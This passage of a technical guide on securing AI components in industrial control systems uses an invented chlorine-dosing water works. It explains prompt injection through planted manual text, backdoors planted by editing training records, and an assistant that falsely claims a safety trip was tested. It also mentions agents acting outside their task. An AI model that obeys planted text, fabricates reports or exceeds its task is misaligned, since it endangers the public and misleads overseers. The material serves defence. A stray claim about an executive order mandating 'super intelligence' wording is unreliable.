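# Securing AI components in physical infrastructure against tampering, weak security and careless integration

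## AI components in physical systems and four ways they fail

In a cyber-physical system, such as a water works, a power grid or a robot, computers sense and act on physical equipment. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls industrial equipment, as distinct from the information technology (IT) of offices. Organisations increasingly build AI into OT, according to US National Security Agency guidance summarised in ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. An AI component is a machine-learned model together with the software, hardware, data feeds and update channel it needs to run. Securing an AI component means keeping it from causing physical harm, whether the problem starts with an attacker, the people who installed it or the model.

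Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* that timing, concurrency (many things happening at once) and physical dynamics distinguish these systems from pure IT. For example, a pump keeps running while its software hangs.

### From the sensor to the control room

The basic unit is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures some property of the process and sends the value to a controller. The controller applies its control algorithm to the reading and the target, called the set point, and sends a command to an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor. The actuator changes the process, and the loop repeats, every few milliseconds in some processes and every few minutes in others. The controller is often a programmable logic controller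 (PLC), a small industrial computer.

People watch and adjust all this from a screen, the human-machine interface. Behind the screen, a supervisory system gathers readings from many controllers and sends them new set points. Loops can also nest, so that one loop supplies the set point of another. An AI model is often added as an outer loop, choosing the set point for the loops beneath it, even if those are old and conventional.

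Where a faulty control loop could injure people, engineers add a dedicated safety function that brings the equipment to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. It typically has its own sensor, logic and final element, such as a shut-off valve. A safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, grades how reliably it must work when needed, with 4 the most demanding. Its value lies largely in its independence, because a fault in normal control should not be able to disable it. NIST notes that designers used to keep safety systems physically separate from the control network, and that some modern products let the two communicate. An assessor has to find out which arrangement the site has.

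### An invented water works

Suppose a water works disinfects a town's supply with chlorine, and an ordinary PLC controls the dosing. The operator enters a dose in milligrams of chlorine per litre of water, and the PLC multiplies it by the measured flow to set the dosing pump's speed. At a dose of 2 milligrams per litre, or 2 grams per cubic metre, and a flow of 500 cubic metres an hour, the pump delivers 1,000 grams of chlorine an hour.

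A machine-learning model on a server at the works recommends the dose. It reads flow, temperature, turbidity (cloudiness) and remaining chlorine from the historian, the database that stores the plant's readings. The operator sees the recommendation on a screen and enters that figure or a different one. The vendor sends a retrained version of the model every three months over a remote connection.

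The operators also have an assistant, a language model that an outside supplier hosts. It answers questions using manuals, maintenance records and a copy of the plant data that the works sends to the office network. The assistant is not connected to the controller and sends it no commands, but its answers still affect the plant because people act on them.

The last part is the trip, which has its own chlorine analyser and a simple circuit that cuts power to the dosing pump when chlorine in the water passes a fixed limit. It accepts no input from the network and sends only its status to the screen.

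The trip automatically guards against too much chlorine, but not too little. When it stops the pump, it makes underdosing worse unless somebody also stops the water. Catching a recommendation that is too low therefore depends on an operator noticing the reading.

### Where AI sits in the Purdue model

The long-standing Purdue model divides an industrial site into levels, with the physical process at the bottom and the business offices at the top. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, list AI uses by level in guidance they issued with partners in December 2025. The table gives their list, with the invented works alongside.

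| Level | Equipment | AI uses | At the water works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations | Plant sensors, dosing pump |
| 1 | Local controllers such as PLCs | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state | Dosing controller |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and screens for one process or line | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators | Operator's screen |
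| 3 | Site-wide systems, including historians | Prediction of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators | Historian, dosing model |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models and agents for workflow; joint analysis of OT and IT data; threat detection | Assistant |

The table has no row for the trip because it is deliberately kept separate from the stack. The agencies' examples include both established and potential uses, so the table shows where AI can be used but not how common each use is. Predictive models are generally used at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they often work on data exported from the plant.

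Most of these uses are advisory. A model at level 2 or 3 raises an alert or suggests a repair date, and a person acts on it. At level 1, however, a model that balances loads inside a controller moves equipment without human approval. The agencies also expect vendors to sell more "intelligent devices" with built-in AI for engineering and modifying control. Autonomous cyber defence, which they place at the business levels, can also affect the plant even though it isn't bought as a controller, because a security tool that blocks a suspicious connection may cut off something the plant needs.

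A model that is meant only to advise can also end up in control without any change to the wiring. If the operator at the water works has accepted the recommended dose every shift for a year and no longer checks it, the model is setting the dose.

### Safety, security and the trouble with patching

Operational technology (OT) engineers distinguish safety from security. Safety concerns harm to people and property, and functional safety is the part of it that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Security concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and of the systems that hold it. A plant can be strong in one and weak in the other, for example if its security is excellent but a trip limit is badly chosen, or if its trip works perfectly but anyone on the internet can reach a controller.

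Safety and security can conflict. Locking an account after three wrong passwords is good practice in an office, but in a control room it can shut out the operator who needs access during a chlorine leak. According to NIST, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." Habits from safety engineering can also mislead. Engineers install spares to protect against random breakdowns, but NIST cautions that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack. For example, an intruder who has the password to one controller can also get into a spare that uses the same password.

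The water works cannot install a patch overnight and restart the machine, as an office usually would, because dosing has to continue as long as water flows. According to NIST, OT owners often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead, the vendor and the user both need to test an update thoroughly, and some systems then have to be revalidated. Much of the equipment runs operating systems that no longer receive patches. Some of it lacks encryption, error logging or even password protection, and may not have enough memory to add them. An owner who installs a third-party security product without the vendor's approval can lose the support contract.

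IT components last three to five years, while OT components last 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer. AI components fit poorly with these lifespans because their models may be replaced much more often. If the water works received a new model every three months, it would go through 60 versions during the 15-year life of its dosing controller. By ordinary OT standards, each version is a software change that someone should test.

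Some other borrowed remedies are too slow for physical systems. Hatami and colleagues describe a power-grid protection relay that works on a 4-millisecond cycle. One method of detecting faked audio or video checks the faint trace that mains electricity leaves in a recording, but it needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal. The relay would complete at least 3,750 cycles in that time. The method may still help to check that a spoken command came from a real operator, but it is too slow to use within the relay's control loop.

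*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, finds the same mismatch in research. Researchers often assume offline evaluation and transparent models, while operators run continuous processes and use black-box models from vendors. Official guidance is still catching up. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes new or expanded material on AI and machine learning for the next edition of the institute's OT guide.

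### Four causes of failure

When an AI component contributes to harm, or nearly does, the cause is usually one of four kinds, which are worth distinguishing because they need different fixes.

An ordinary security weakness is a flaw that any software can have, with or without machine learning, such as a default password, a hard-coded key or an exposed port. At the water works, the server that runs the dosing model has a maintenance page that still accepts the factory password. A stranger finds the page, logs in and switches the server off on the day of a storm, when the river turns muddy and the operators most want a recommendation.

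Tampering is the deliberate alteration of a model, its training data, its hardware or its inputs. For example, someone with access to the historian could edit last summer's records so that low doses appear to have worked well in warm water. The next retrained model would reproduce the false pattern and recommend lower doses whenever the weather is hot. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker can also tamper with the inputs without changing the model. An adversarial input is designed to make a model give a wrong output. In prompt injection, the attacker plants text in material that a language model reads, such as a supplier's manual, so that the model treats the text as an instruction.

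Careless integration is a fault in how people connect, configure or operate the component, and it needs no attacker. For example, a technician at the works replaces a broken temperature probe with one that reports in Fahrenheit. When the water is at 10 degrees Celsius, the probe sends 50, which the dosing model treats as 50 degrees Celsius, far hotter than any water in its training data. The model's recommendation is then nonsense, even though the probe is accurate and the model is exactly as the vendor shipped it.

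Model misbehaviour is harmful output or action from an unaltered, correctly connected model that received true inputs. For example, an operator asks the assistant whether anyone has tested the trip this month. The model has the correct maintenance log, which shows no test since last month, but it answers that the trip passed a test on Tuesday. The category also includes a software agent that takes steps outside its task although nobody has interfered with it. The definition works by exclusion, so anyone who blames the model first has to show that the inputs were true, the connections sound and the files intact.

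Drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs when the process or its data have changed since training, can fall under two of these headings. Suppose the works starts to draw from a different river and the model's recommendations slowly go wrong. This meets the definition of model misbehaviour, because nobody altered the model and its inputs are correct. But if the managers changed the river without checking the model against the new water, careless integration is the more useful label, because the fault lies primarily in how they operated the model, which they can fix.

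### How the causes combine

A single incident can involve several causes. In a break-in, for example, an attacker gets in through a weak password and then tampers with the system. An investigator should record both the weak password and the tampering, because fixing the password does not undo the tampering. Even if the plant changes the factory-set password the next morning, the altered training records stay in the data historian and are used to train the next model.

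Integration faults can widen the damage in the same way. If an installer had given the assistant permission to write to the controller, perhaps to save the operators typing, a sentence planted in a manual could change the dose without going through an operator.

Thapa and colleagues describe a longer, hypothetical chain of events on an electricity grid. A transmission company uses a vendor's AI assistant that draws on manuals, incident tickets and vendor notices, and an adversary corrupts one of those sources. The assistant then recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. An operator who is tired, short of time and missing information accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. The action changes protection settings and stresses neighbouring systems, while other tools reuse the same false information and slow the recovery. The attack counts as tampering, but the flaw that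 let the adversary reach the source could be an ordinary security weakness or careless integration.

They use the story to argue that labels for attack types and lifecycle stages do not explain how one corrupted document becomes a failure of the whole system. They propose to track how failures enter, spread, escape human control and exceed the organisation's ability to respond. The same objection applies to sorting failures by cause. An engineer who knows the cause knows what to repair but little about how far the harm will spread, which depends on what the component can reach. The paper's evidence is thinnest on this point. Of the sources reviewed, 157 bear on new attack and defence capabilities and only 23 on spread between systems, a gap the paper attributes to the difficulty of observing such cascades. A list of causes also does not show how often each one occurs, which requires incident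 records.

### The Department of Homeland Security's scheme

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) grouped the same risks differently in guidelines that it announced on 29 April 2024, as SC Media reported. The guidelines use three categories, according to *Security snippets DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells. CISA, a DHS agency, had issued a preliminary version of the categories in December 2023, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reproduces the definitions. In attacks using AI, the attacker uses it to plan, automate or scale up a physical or cyber attack. Attacks targeting AI systems manipulate the AI that supports the infrastructure. Failures in design and implementation are deficiencies in how people plan, build or run the AI that lead to malfunction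 or unintended behaviour.

The category of attacks using AI matches none of the four causes, because it describes the attacker's tools and the other categories describe the victim's equipment. A water works with no AI can suffer such an attack. Whether the attacker uses AI also makes less difference to repairs than one might expect. CISA has responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used language models to automate parts of an intrusion. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes the agency's finding that these tools change neither the attackers' techniques nor the vulnerabilities they target. They add speed and scale. For the water works, the factory password is the same vulnerability as before, but somebody will probably find it sooner.

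The DHS category of design and implementation failures, however, is too broad for an engineer. It includes both the Fahrenheit probe and the assistant's false answer, even though rewiring fixes only the probe. DHS designed the categories to help federal agencies survey risks across whole sectors, and even for that purpose the early results were weak. GAO examined 17 sector assessments from the first round, which agencies had 90 days to prepare. Only one estimated how likely any risk was, and none fully evaluated the level of risk.

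The scheme's current status is unclear. DHS wrote the guidelines under Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. GAO recommended that DHS improve its guidance on AI risk assessment, and that recommendation was still open in February 2026, with completion estimated for 31 March 2027. DHS attributed the delay to a pause in its wider infrastructure policy during a federal review. As of October 2025, the guidelines were not among the DHS documents listed in CISA's *Partner AI Publications*, though this does not show that DHS had withdrawn them. An assessor can still use the three categories as vocabulary, but it would be unwise to cite them as current federal policy. A search for successor guidelines should also include the term "super intelligence", because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence".

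## Deciding what the AI component may control

Before anyone installs an AI component, an engineer has to decide whether the plant needs AI for the job and, if so, how much the component may do on its own. This decision limits the harm from all four causes of failure. If the dosing model at the water works can only recommend a dose, an attacker who takes it over still has to get a bad dose past the operator. The operator also has a chance to catch a dose that is wrong by accident.

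### Whether to use AI at all

The most direct official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, the joint guidance whose list of AI uses appears above. Three US bodies (CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency's AI security centre) issued it on 3 December 2025 with the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies encourage owners to follow the guidance but do not require them to.

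The guidance has four principles. Owners should understand AI and train their staff in its risks. They should consider whether and how to use it in their plant, including what data it needs and what the vendor can see. They should set up governance, with named responsibilities and thorough testing. They should build oversight and failsafe mechanisms into the system.

In their principle on AI use in the plant, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to check whether an established technology would do the job before they pursue a newer and more complex one. Owners should compare security, performance, complexity, cost and the effect on safety, and ask whether they have the staff to maintain an AI system.

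The agencies illustrate this with an invented business case, in which an organisation considers using AI to predict failures of an industrial generator. It wants to detect failures 30 days ahead. The project succeeds if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and overall equipment effectiveness rises by 10%. The system must also protect the data it gathers, log any access to that data, keep data collection within 80% of network bandwidth and rarely raise false alarms.

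As a template, the business case has two gaps. It lists only the risk that staff replace equipment too early, and omits the risk that the model misses a failing generator. A miss could do more harm, because staff who trust the model may stop looking for faults. The agencies also ask for a comparison with other methods, such as an alarm that sounds when vibration passes a fixed limit, but the business case omits this.

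At the water works, the obvious alternative to the dosing model is a conventional feedback loop that raises the dose when the remaining chlorine falls. The loop needs no training data, and an engineer can test it against a written specification. But it reacts only after the chlorine has dropped, while a model that also reads turbidity and temperature might raise the dose earlier. The works could run both on last year's records and buy the model only if the improvement is worth the upkeep. The alternative to the assistant is an ordinary search tool, which would show the operator the page of the maintenance log and cannot invent a test.

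### Four degrees of authority

If AI passes that comparison, the works can let it observe, advise, change set points or act directly on the equipment.

An observe-only model reads plant data and records the doses it would have recommended, without showing them to the operator. Engineers can then compare them with the doses that operators chose, at almost no risk to the water. This arrangement still needs a data connection, and the agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, so that the system has no standing access to the plant network. Observing improves nothing until somebody uses the results, so it suits a trial period.

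An advisory model shows its figure to a person, who decides what to do. The works benefits from the model and still has someone who can notice that 50 degrees is far too hot for river water. But the operator has more to read, and false alarms can distract from real ones. The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend teaching operators to check its output by other means, such as a separate sensor or their own senses.

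If the dosing model had authority over set points, it would write the dose into the PLC, which would still calculate the pump speed. The model could adjust the dose every few minutes, day and night, whereas an operator might do so once a shift. But an error would then reach the water without a person checking it, and the agencies caution that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They suggest adding points at which a human must step in, for instance when a second sensor disagrees. It also helps to limit the values the model can send and to have a fallback, a conventional or manual mode that takes over when the model is distrusted or unavailable.

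A model that acts directly would replace the PLC and drive the pump. This makes sense where no conventional controller can do the work, as with a robot that must grasp objects of unknown shape. The water works doesn't need such a model, because a conventional controller can easily multiply a dose by a flow. In general, the agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and delay. Either a person or a model may be too slow for a fast process.

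The agencies are blunter about language models, which they write "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and can fabricate a plausible but false response. This advice covers decisions, so it does not forbid the water works from having an assistant, but it counts against letting the assistant's answer settle whether the trip needs a test.

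### The usage levels and technology classes of ISO/IEC TR 5469

Engineers also need to know how close a component is to the safety function. ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report from two international standards bodies, offers an example scheme for this but sets no requirements. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) reports that the drafters worked in liaison with the team that maintains IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) has adopted the same text in India. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still in draft.

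The scheme has two axes. One, the usage level, describes how the AI relates to the safety function. The examples in the table below are invented for the water works.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | A model that decides when the trip fires |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A model that checks the trip's analyser for faults |
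| B1 | A development tool only, where the resulting function can make automated decisions | A tool that generates the trip's logic |
| B2 | A development tool only, without automated decisions | A tool that drafts tests for the trip |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A model that influences how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and behaviour control | A model that forecasts when to order chlorine |

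Usage levels do not measure how independently of people a model operates. A model that controls the dosing pump by itself could be at level C, while one that only reports faults in the trip's analyser is at level A2.

The other axis is the technology class, which depends on whether engineers can show that the AI has the properties required for safety. In Class I, they can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. A simple linear formula with hand-chosen parameters would usually qualify. In Class II, those standards cover only some of the required properties, but engineers can identify extra methods, such as additional testing, to cover the rest. In Class III, no known methods cover the rest. One component can contain parts of different classes. The software libraries beneath a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or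 III.

The requirements depend on both the level and the class. At levels A1 to C, a Class I component can follow existing standards, a Class II component needs the extra methods, and the text gives no known way to reduce the risk sufficiently for a Class III component. At these levels, the model may learn only during development. At level D, existing safety concepts are enough for every class, and the model may keep learning while in use. An owner with a hard-to-verify model therefore has a strong incentive to claim level D, so an assessor should examine that claim closely.

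The dosing model belongs at level C because a bad recommendation can raise the dose until the trip has to act, even though the model is not part of the trip. The text's example of level C is this kind of effect, a change in the demand rate on a safety system. The model's class depends on how the vendor built it. A short formula that engineers can check may be Class I, and a neural network is probably Class II if the vendor can supply enough evidence. Quarterly retraining is compatible with level C as long as the vendor trains each version offline and the works verifies it as a new version.

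According to a note in the text, level C includes AI whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. This reasonably describes the model's role in overdosing, because the trip guards against it. No trip guards against underdosing, so if operators come to rely on the model to keep the dose high enough, they are using it for protection without anyone having assessed it for that purpose.

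As described, the assistant is at level C. It sits on the office network and cannot reach the trip, but level D requires control of behaviour as well as segregation. If the assistant answers that the trip passed a test on Tuesday, and a technician then skips the test, it has affected the safety function through a person. A large language model is most plausibly Class III, and the text has no solution for Class III at level C. The works can move the assistant towards level D by requiring staff to take dosing figures and the state of the trip only from the original records, and by enforcing that rule.

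Neither axis gives a reliability figure. Nemko Digital, a certification company, lists the lack of quantitative SIL mappings for AI among the text's limitations. An assessor who has placed a model at level C still has to work out how the model affects the accident rate.

### The arithmetic of a safety function

*AI at work* (2021) explains that IEC 61508 defines the four safety integrity levels (SILs) and that a related standard, IEC 61511, covers the process industry. For a safety function that has to act no more than once a year, the level depends on the average probability that it fails when needed. SIL 2, for example, covers probabilities from 0.1% up to 1%.

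Suppose that the chlorine at the works would reach a dangerous level once in 10 years if there were no trip. Engineers call each such occasion a demand on the trip. Suppose also that the trip fails on 0.5% of demands, which is within SIL 2. The accident rate is the demand rate multiplied by the probability of failure:

0.1 demands a year × 0.005 = 0.0005 accidents a year, or one in 2,000 years.

The AI component can change the demand rate in either direction, and an attacker can change both numbers.

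| Situation | Demands a year | Chance that the trip fails | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.1 | 0.5% | One in 2,000 years |
| A good model halves the demands | 0.05 | 0.5% | One in 4,000 years |
| A faulty model raises demands to one a year | 1 | 0.5% | One in 200 years |
| An attacker forces a demand every week | 52 | 0.5% | About one in 4 years |
| An attacker disables the trip and waits | 0.1 | 100% | One in 10 years |
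| An attacker disables the trip and forces a demand every week | 52 | 100% | One within a week |

The figure of one accident in 4 years is only a rough guide, because the low-demand measure isn't valid for a trip that faces weekly demands. For more frequent demands, IEC 61508 uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. The difference matters because 0.5% is an average over time. Suppose technicians test the trip once a year and any fault lasts until the next test. A fault then lasts six months on average, so a 0.5% chance of finding the trip broken corresponds to one breakdown in 100 years. An attacker who forced a demand every week would hit that fault within days, causing about one accident in 100 years. The figure of one in 4 years applies to a trip that fails afresh on one demand in 200, perhaps because a relay occasionally sticks. In both cases, the weekly demands remove most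 of the protection the works was relying on.

An attacker is also unlikely to be able to continue for years, because staff would investigate a trip that fired every week. If the attacker forced ten demands before staff stopped the attack, the chance of an accident with the sticking relay would be about 5%.

More fundamentally, the multiplication treats demands and failures as independent. An attacker can make them coincide, for example by waiting until technicians have switched the trip off for maintenance. The maintenance records that the assistant reads may contain the date.

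An attacker can force a demand more easily if the dosing model writes the dose into the PLC, because controlling the model is then enough. If the model only advises, the attacker also needs an operator to enter a dangerous dose, and to do so again the following week.

### The attack on a plant's safety controllers

Attackers have targeted a plant's safety function before. In 2017, they placed malware known as TRISIS or TRITON in the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant, which MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) locates in Saudi Arabia. The Triconex controllers, made by Schneider Electric, monitored systems for tasks such as burner management and sulphur recovery. A malfunction there could have caused explosions and released toxic gas, according to Urgent Communications' *Indictment of Russian national offers glimpse into methodical targeting of energy firm*.

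The attackers got into the plant's office network, moved through the control network and reached the safety system, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). They then altered the controllers' software in memory, which gave them complete remote control of the devices. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* reports that this was easier because the safety system was connected to the operations network, against standard practice, and its physical key switch was in the position that allows reprogramming.

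The plant survived because the malware had bugs. Several controllers detected an anomaly and shut the plant down safely, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intruders. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment in which prosecutors allege that the malware caused two emergency shutdowns and that the conspirators designed it to let the plant run unsafely while everything appeared normal. No court has tested these allegations, though the US government has publicly attributed the malware to a Russian state research institute.

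This attack did not involve AI, and we can't tell from one plant how often such attacks happen. But FireEye Mandiant, a security company, found the same group inside a second critical infrastructure facility. The FBI warns that attackers could design something similar for other makes of safety system. It advises owners to keep safety systems on isolated networks, to let data leave them only through one-way gateways, and to raise an alarm whenever a controller's key is in the programming position.

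The attack is a reason for the water works to keep the trip as simple as it is, with nothing an intruder could reprogram over the network. A vendor might offer to connect the trip to the dosing model so that the model can predict when the trip will fire. That connection could also give an intruder a path to the trip that does not exist today. The 0.5% in the calculation would then need a new justification, because it covers random faults but not sabotage.

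### More authority or less

Speed is the best argument for giving AI a larger role. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a system for ships taking on compressed hydrogen. A leak develops over seconds and operators must decide within minutes, but a conventional simulation of the gas takes hours. The system estimates the size of the leak from early sensor readings, then within seconds forecasts how the gas will spread and estimates how certain that forecast is. In tests, its error in hydrogen concentration was about 0.018, compared with a sensor precision of 0.01. However, the test data came from releases in an open-ended channel, because the researchers knew of no publicly available data from the relevant space on a ship.

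Even this argument covers only an advisory system. The forecast goes to the operators, who can act before the gas becomes flammable, and an independent emergency shutdown with conventional logic remains the last barrier. Flehmig and colleagues assign the system to usage level D because the shutdown works without it. That classification is debatable, because the forecast is meant to let operators avoid an emergency shutdown. The system is therefore meant to change the demand rate, which is the example of level C in ISO/IEC TR 5469. If a falsely reassuring forecast kept operators from acting, the shutdown would face more demands. The level matters because only level D would allow a model that nobody can fully verify.

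Efficiency and the risk of human error are also reasons to give the AI component more authority. The agencies list lower costs and better decisions among AI's potential benefits, and fatigue does not affect a model. If the dosing model wrote its figure directly to the PLC, no operator could type 20 instead of 2.0. However, a conventional limit on the values the screen accepts would catch the same error, so this benefit alone does not justify the change.

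People who want AI to have less authority usually want a human to oversee it, but ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes that human oversight sometimes fails to reduce risk to a suitable level and can even add risk. In its example, a driver who does not know there is black ice on the road cannot see why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over. At the water works, an operator might likewise reject a high dose because the river still looks clear, even though the model has correctly detected the first signs of a storm. Showing the operator which readings led to the recommendation would help, but the agencies consider it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI are adequate for industrial plants.

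The choice should depend mainly on how fast the process moves. If operators at the water works have time to check a recommendation against the instruments, speed is a weak reason to give the dosing model control, and it should stay advisory. Before letting the model set the dose itself, engineers would have to add an independent function that stops the water when chlorine is too low, because automatic dosing would give operators less reason to watch the chlorine reading.

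## Finding and closing ordinary security weaknesses

Keeping the dosing model advisory limits what an intruder can do with it, but the model still runs on a server whose passwords, network ports and software libraries can have the same flaws as those on any other server. To find these flaws, an engineer lists every part and connection, marks the connections between parts that are trusted to different degrees, groups the equipment into zones and decides how capable an attacker each zone must withstand. The engineer then ranks the ways an attacker could get in and closes them. This procedure and most of the weaknesses it finds predate the use of AI in plants.

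### Attacks on conventional controllers

In November 2023, attackers took over a controller at a pressure-boosting station of the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. They put an anti-Israel message on its display because its maker, Unitronics, is an Israeli company. Staff switched to manual operation and the water kept flowing. CISA and its partners linked the attackers to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. They concluded that the attackers had probably got in through controllers that were exposed to the internet and had a default password or no password.

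Attacks in 2026 did more physical damage. Over about six months, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing pressure loss and flooding, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. They also stopped a gas-turbine plant in the UK for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI.

Five US agencies, including CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency, issued a separate warning on 19 August 2026. SC Media reported that unidentified attackers were using AI against Siemens S7 controllers at critical infrastructure sites, and that water was one of the sectors most at risk. John Watters, who runs the security company iCounter, said the advisory describes attackers who find exposed controllers through public scanning services, then use AI to write attack scripts and disguise them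 as monitoring tools. The controllers themselves are conventional devices, not AI systems, and many have old firmware and weak passwords, according to John Gallagher of Viakoo, another security company.

Watters also objected that the usual advice (patch, divide the network, monitor it) assumes staff that a small utility doesn't have. Often one person looks after everything from email to the PLCs. That person can't close every weakness at once, so it matters a great deal which ones they close first.

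### Listing every part and connection

For each item, the engineer records its location, owner, software version, accounts and connections, and what stops working if it fails. Somebody has to walk the site as well as check the drawings, because contractors add equipment without updating them. Monitoring software can help by listening to network traffic, which is less risky than actively probing old controllers, since an unexpected message can crash some of them.

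Suppose the walk through the water works reveals a mobile modem connected to the dosing PLC. A contractor fitted it years ago to make adjustments from home, and the PLC still has its default password. The works has the same weakness as Aliquippa, and would have it even if it used no AI.

The dosing model and the assistant then add items of their own.

| What AI adds | At the water works | What to find out |
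|---|---|---|
| Inference server | The software that runs the dosing model and returns a dose | Who can send it requests |
| Remote vendor access | The vendor's connection to the model's server | Whether it is always open, and who has the password |
| Cloud link | The assistant's connection to its supplier | What data leaves the works |
| Update channel | The retrained model every three months, and updates to the libraries beneath it | How the server checks who sent an update |
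| Machine accounts | The model's account on the historian and the assistant's account on the maintenance records | Whether the account can write as well as read |

An inference server is easy to overlook because the vendor supplies it as part of "the model", but it is a program that listens on the network and can have serious flaws. In August 2025, Nvidia patched a chain of flaws in its Triton Inference Server, which is unrelated to the TRITON malware. Researchers at the security company Wiz had found that an attacker could combine them to run code on the server without logging in. At the water works, such an intruder could change the recommended dose without altering the model file, so inspecting only that file would not reveal the change. The inventory therefore needs the name and version of the serving software as well as the version of the model.

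Machine accounts often have too many rights, because the installer wants everything to work the first time and nobody reviews the account afterwards. The dosing model needs to read the historian but not write to it. If its account has write access, an intruder on the model's server can edit the records used to train the next version. A software agent should also have its own account rather than share an employee's, so that the logs show which of them did what and staff can disable the agent without locking out a colleague.

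### Drawing the trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a place where data or commands pass between people or machines that the works trusts to different degrees. There is one between the vendor and the model's server, and another between the office network and the plant. The assistant's cloud link crosses a boundary too, as does the wire that carries the trip's status to the operator's screen. The operator also carries data across a boundary when reading the recommended dose from one system and typing it into another, though a network diagram would omit the operator.

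Engineers then ask what could go wrong at each crossing. A common checklist is Microsoft's STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have).

The vendor's connection, for example, creates several risks. Somebody could pose as the vendor if all its technicians share one password, so each needs a personal account and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Somebody could alter a new model on its way to the works, so the file needs to be checked. A technician could deny having changed a setting unless the works keeps its own log. Plant data could leak through the vendor, and too much network traffic could stop the server during a storm. An intruder who reached the server could also go on to the PLC unless a firewall blocks that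 route. This last risk is the most serious, because a weakness in a component meant only to give advice could let the intruder control the pump.

### Grouping assets into zones and conduits

Engineers can use IEC 62443, the main international series of standards for industrial control system security, to turn this list into a network design. The series divides a system into zones, which are groups of assets with the same security requirements, and conduits, which are groups of communication channels between zones. Part 3-2 requires owners to separate business equipment from control equipment, and either to separate safety equipment from the rest or to treat the whole shared zone as safety-related. It recommends further zones for wireless devices, for temporarily connected equipment such as a technician's laptop, and for devices that connect to outside networks.

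That last recommendation applies to the dosing model's server, because the vendor connects to it from outside. The works therefore gives the server its own zone. Putting it beside the historian, which supplies its data, would be simpler, but anyone who misused the vendor's connection would then be in the same zone as the equipment that runs the plant.

| Zone | Equipment | Target security level |
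|---|---|---|
| Office | Office computers, access to the assistant, the exported copy of plant data | 2 |
| Exchange | A server through which all data and remote connections enter or leave the plant | 2 |
| Model | The dosing model's server | 2 |
| Control | PLC, dosing pump, operator's screen, historian | 3 |
| Safety | The trip and its chlorine analyser | 3 |

The conduits follow from what each zone needs. The historian sends readings to the model, which sends a figure to the operator's screen. The vendor reaches the model's server only through the exchange zone. The trip sends its status to the screen and receives nothing. Any connection that this list does not justify should be removed.

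### Setting target security levels

The right-hand column uses the security levels of IEC 62443, which describe the attacker that a zone must withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks by people with simple means, few resources and general skills. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and specific knowledge of control systems. Level 4 covers attackers with the same means and knowledge, but extensive resources and high motivation.

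Security levels are easy to confuse with safety integrity levels (SILs) because both run from 1 to 4. Unlike a SIL, a security level has no probability attached, because how often a zone is successfully attacked depends on who decides to attack it.

The standard distinguishes between the target level the owner wants, the capability level a product can provide when staff configure it correctly, and the achieved level the installed system has. Suppose the old dosing PLC can provide only level 1 because it can't identify individual users. The works could replace it. Alternatively, the works could keep it, put a firewall in front of it, lock its cabinet and require staff to log in to the one computer that can program it. An assessor would then judge whether the PLC and these protections together meet the target.

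A zone can also have a different target level for each of the seven groups of requirements in IEC 62443: identification of users, control of what they may do, integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, response to events and availability. For the control zone, the works might set level 1 for confidentiality and level 3 for the other six groups, because a false chlorine reading is dangerous, while disclosing the true reading would do little harm.

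### Ranking the entry points and closing them

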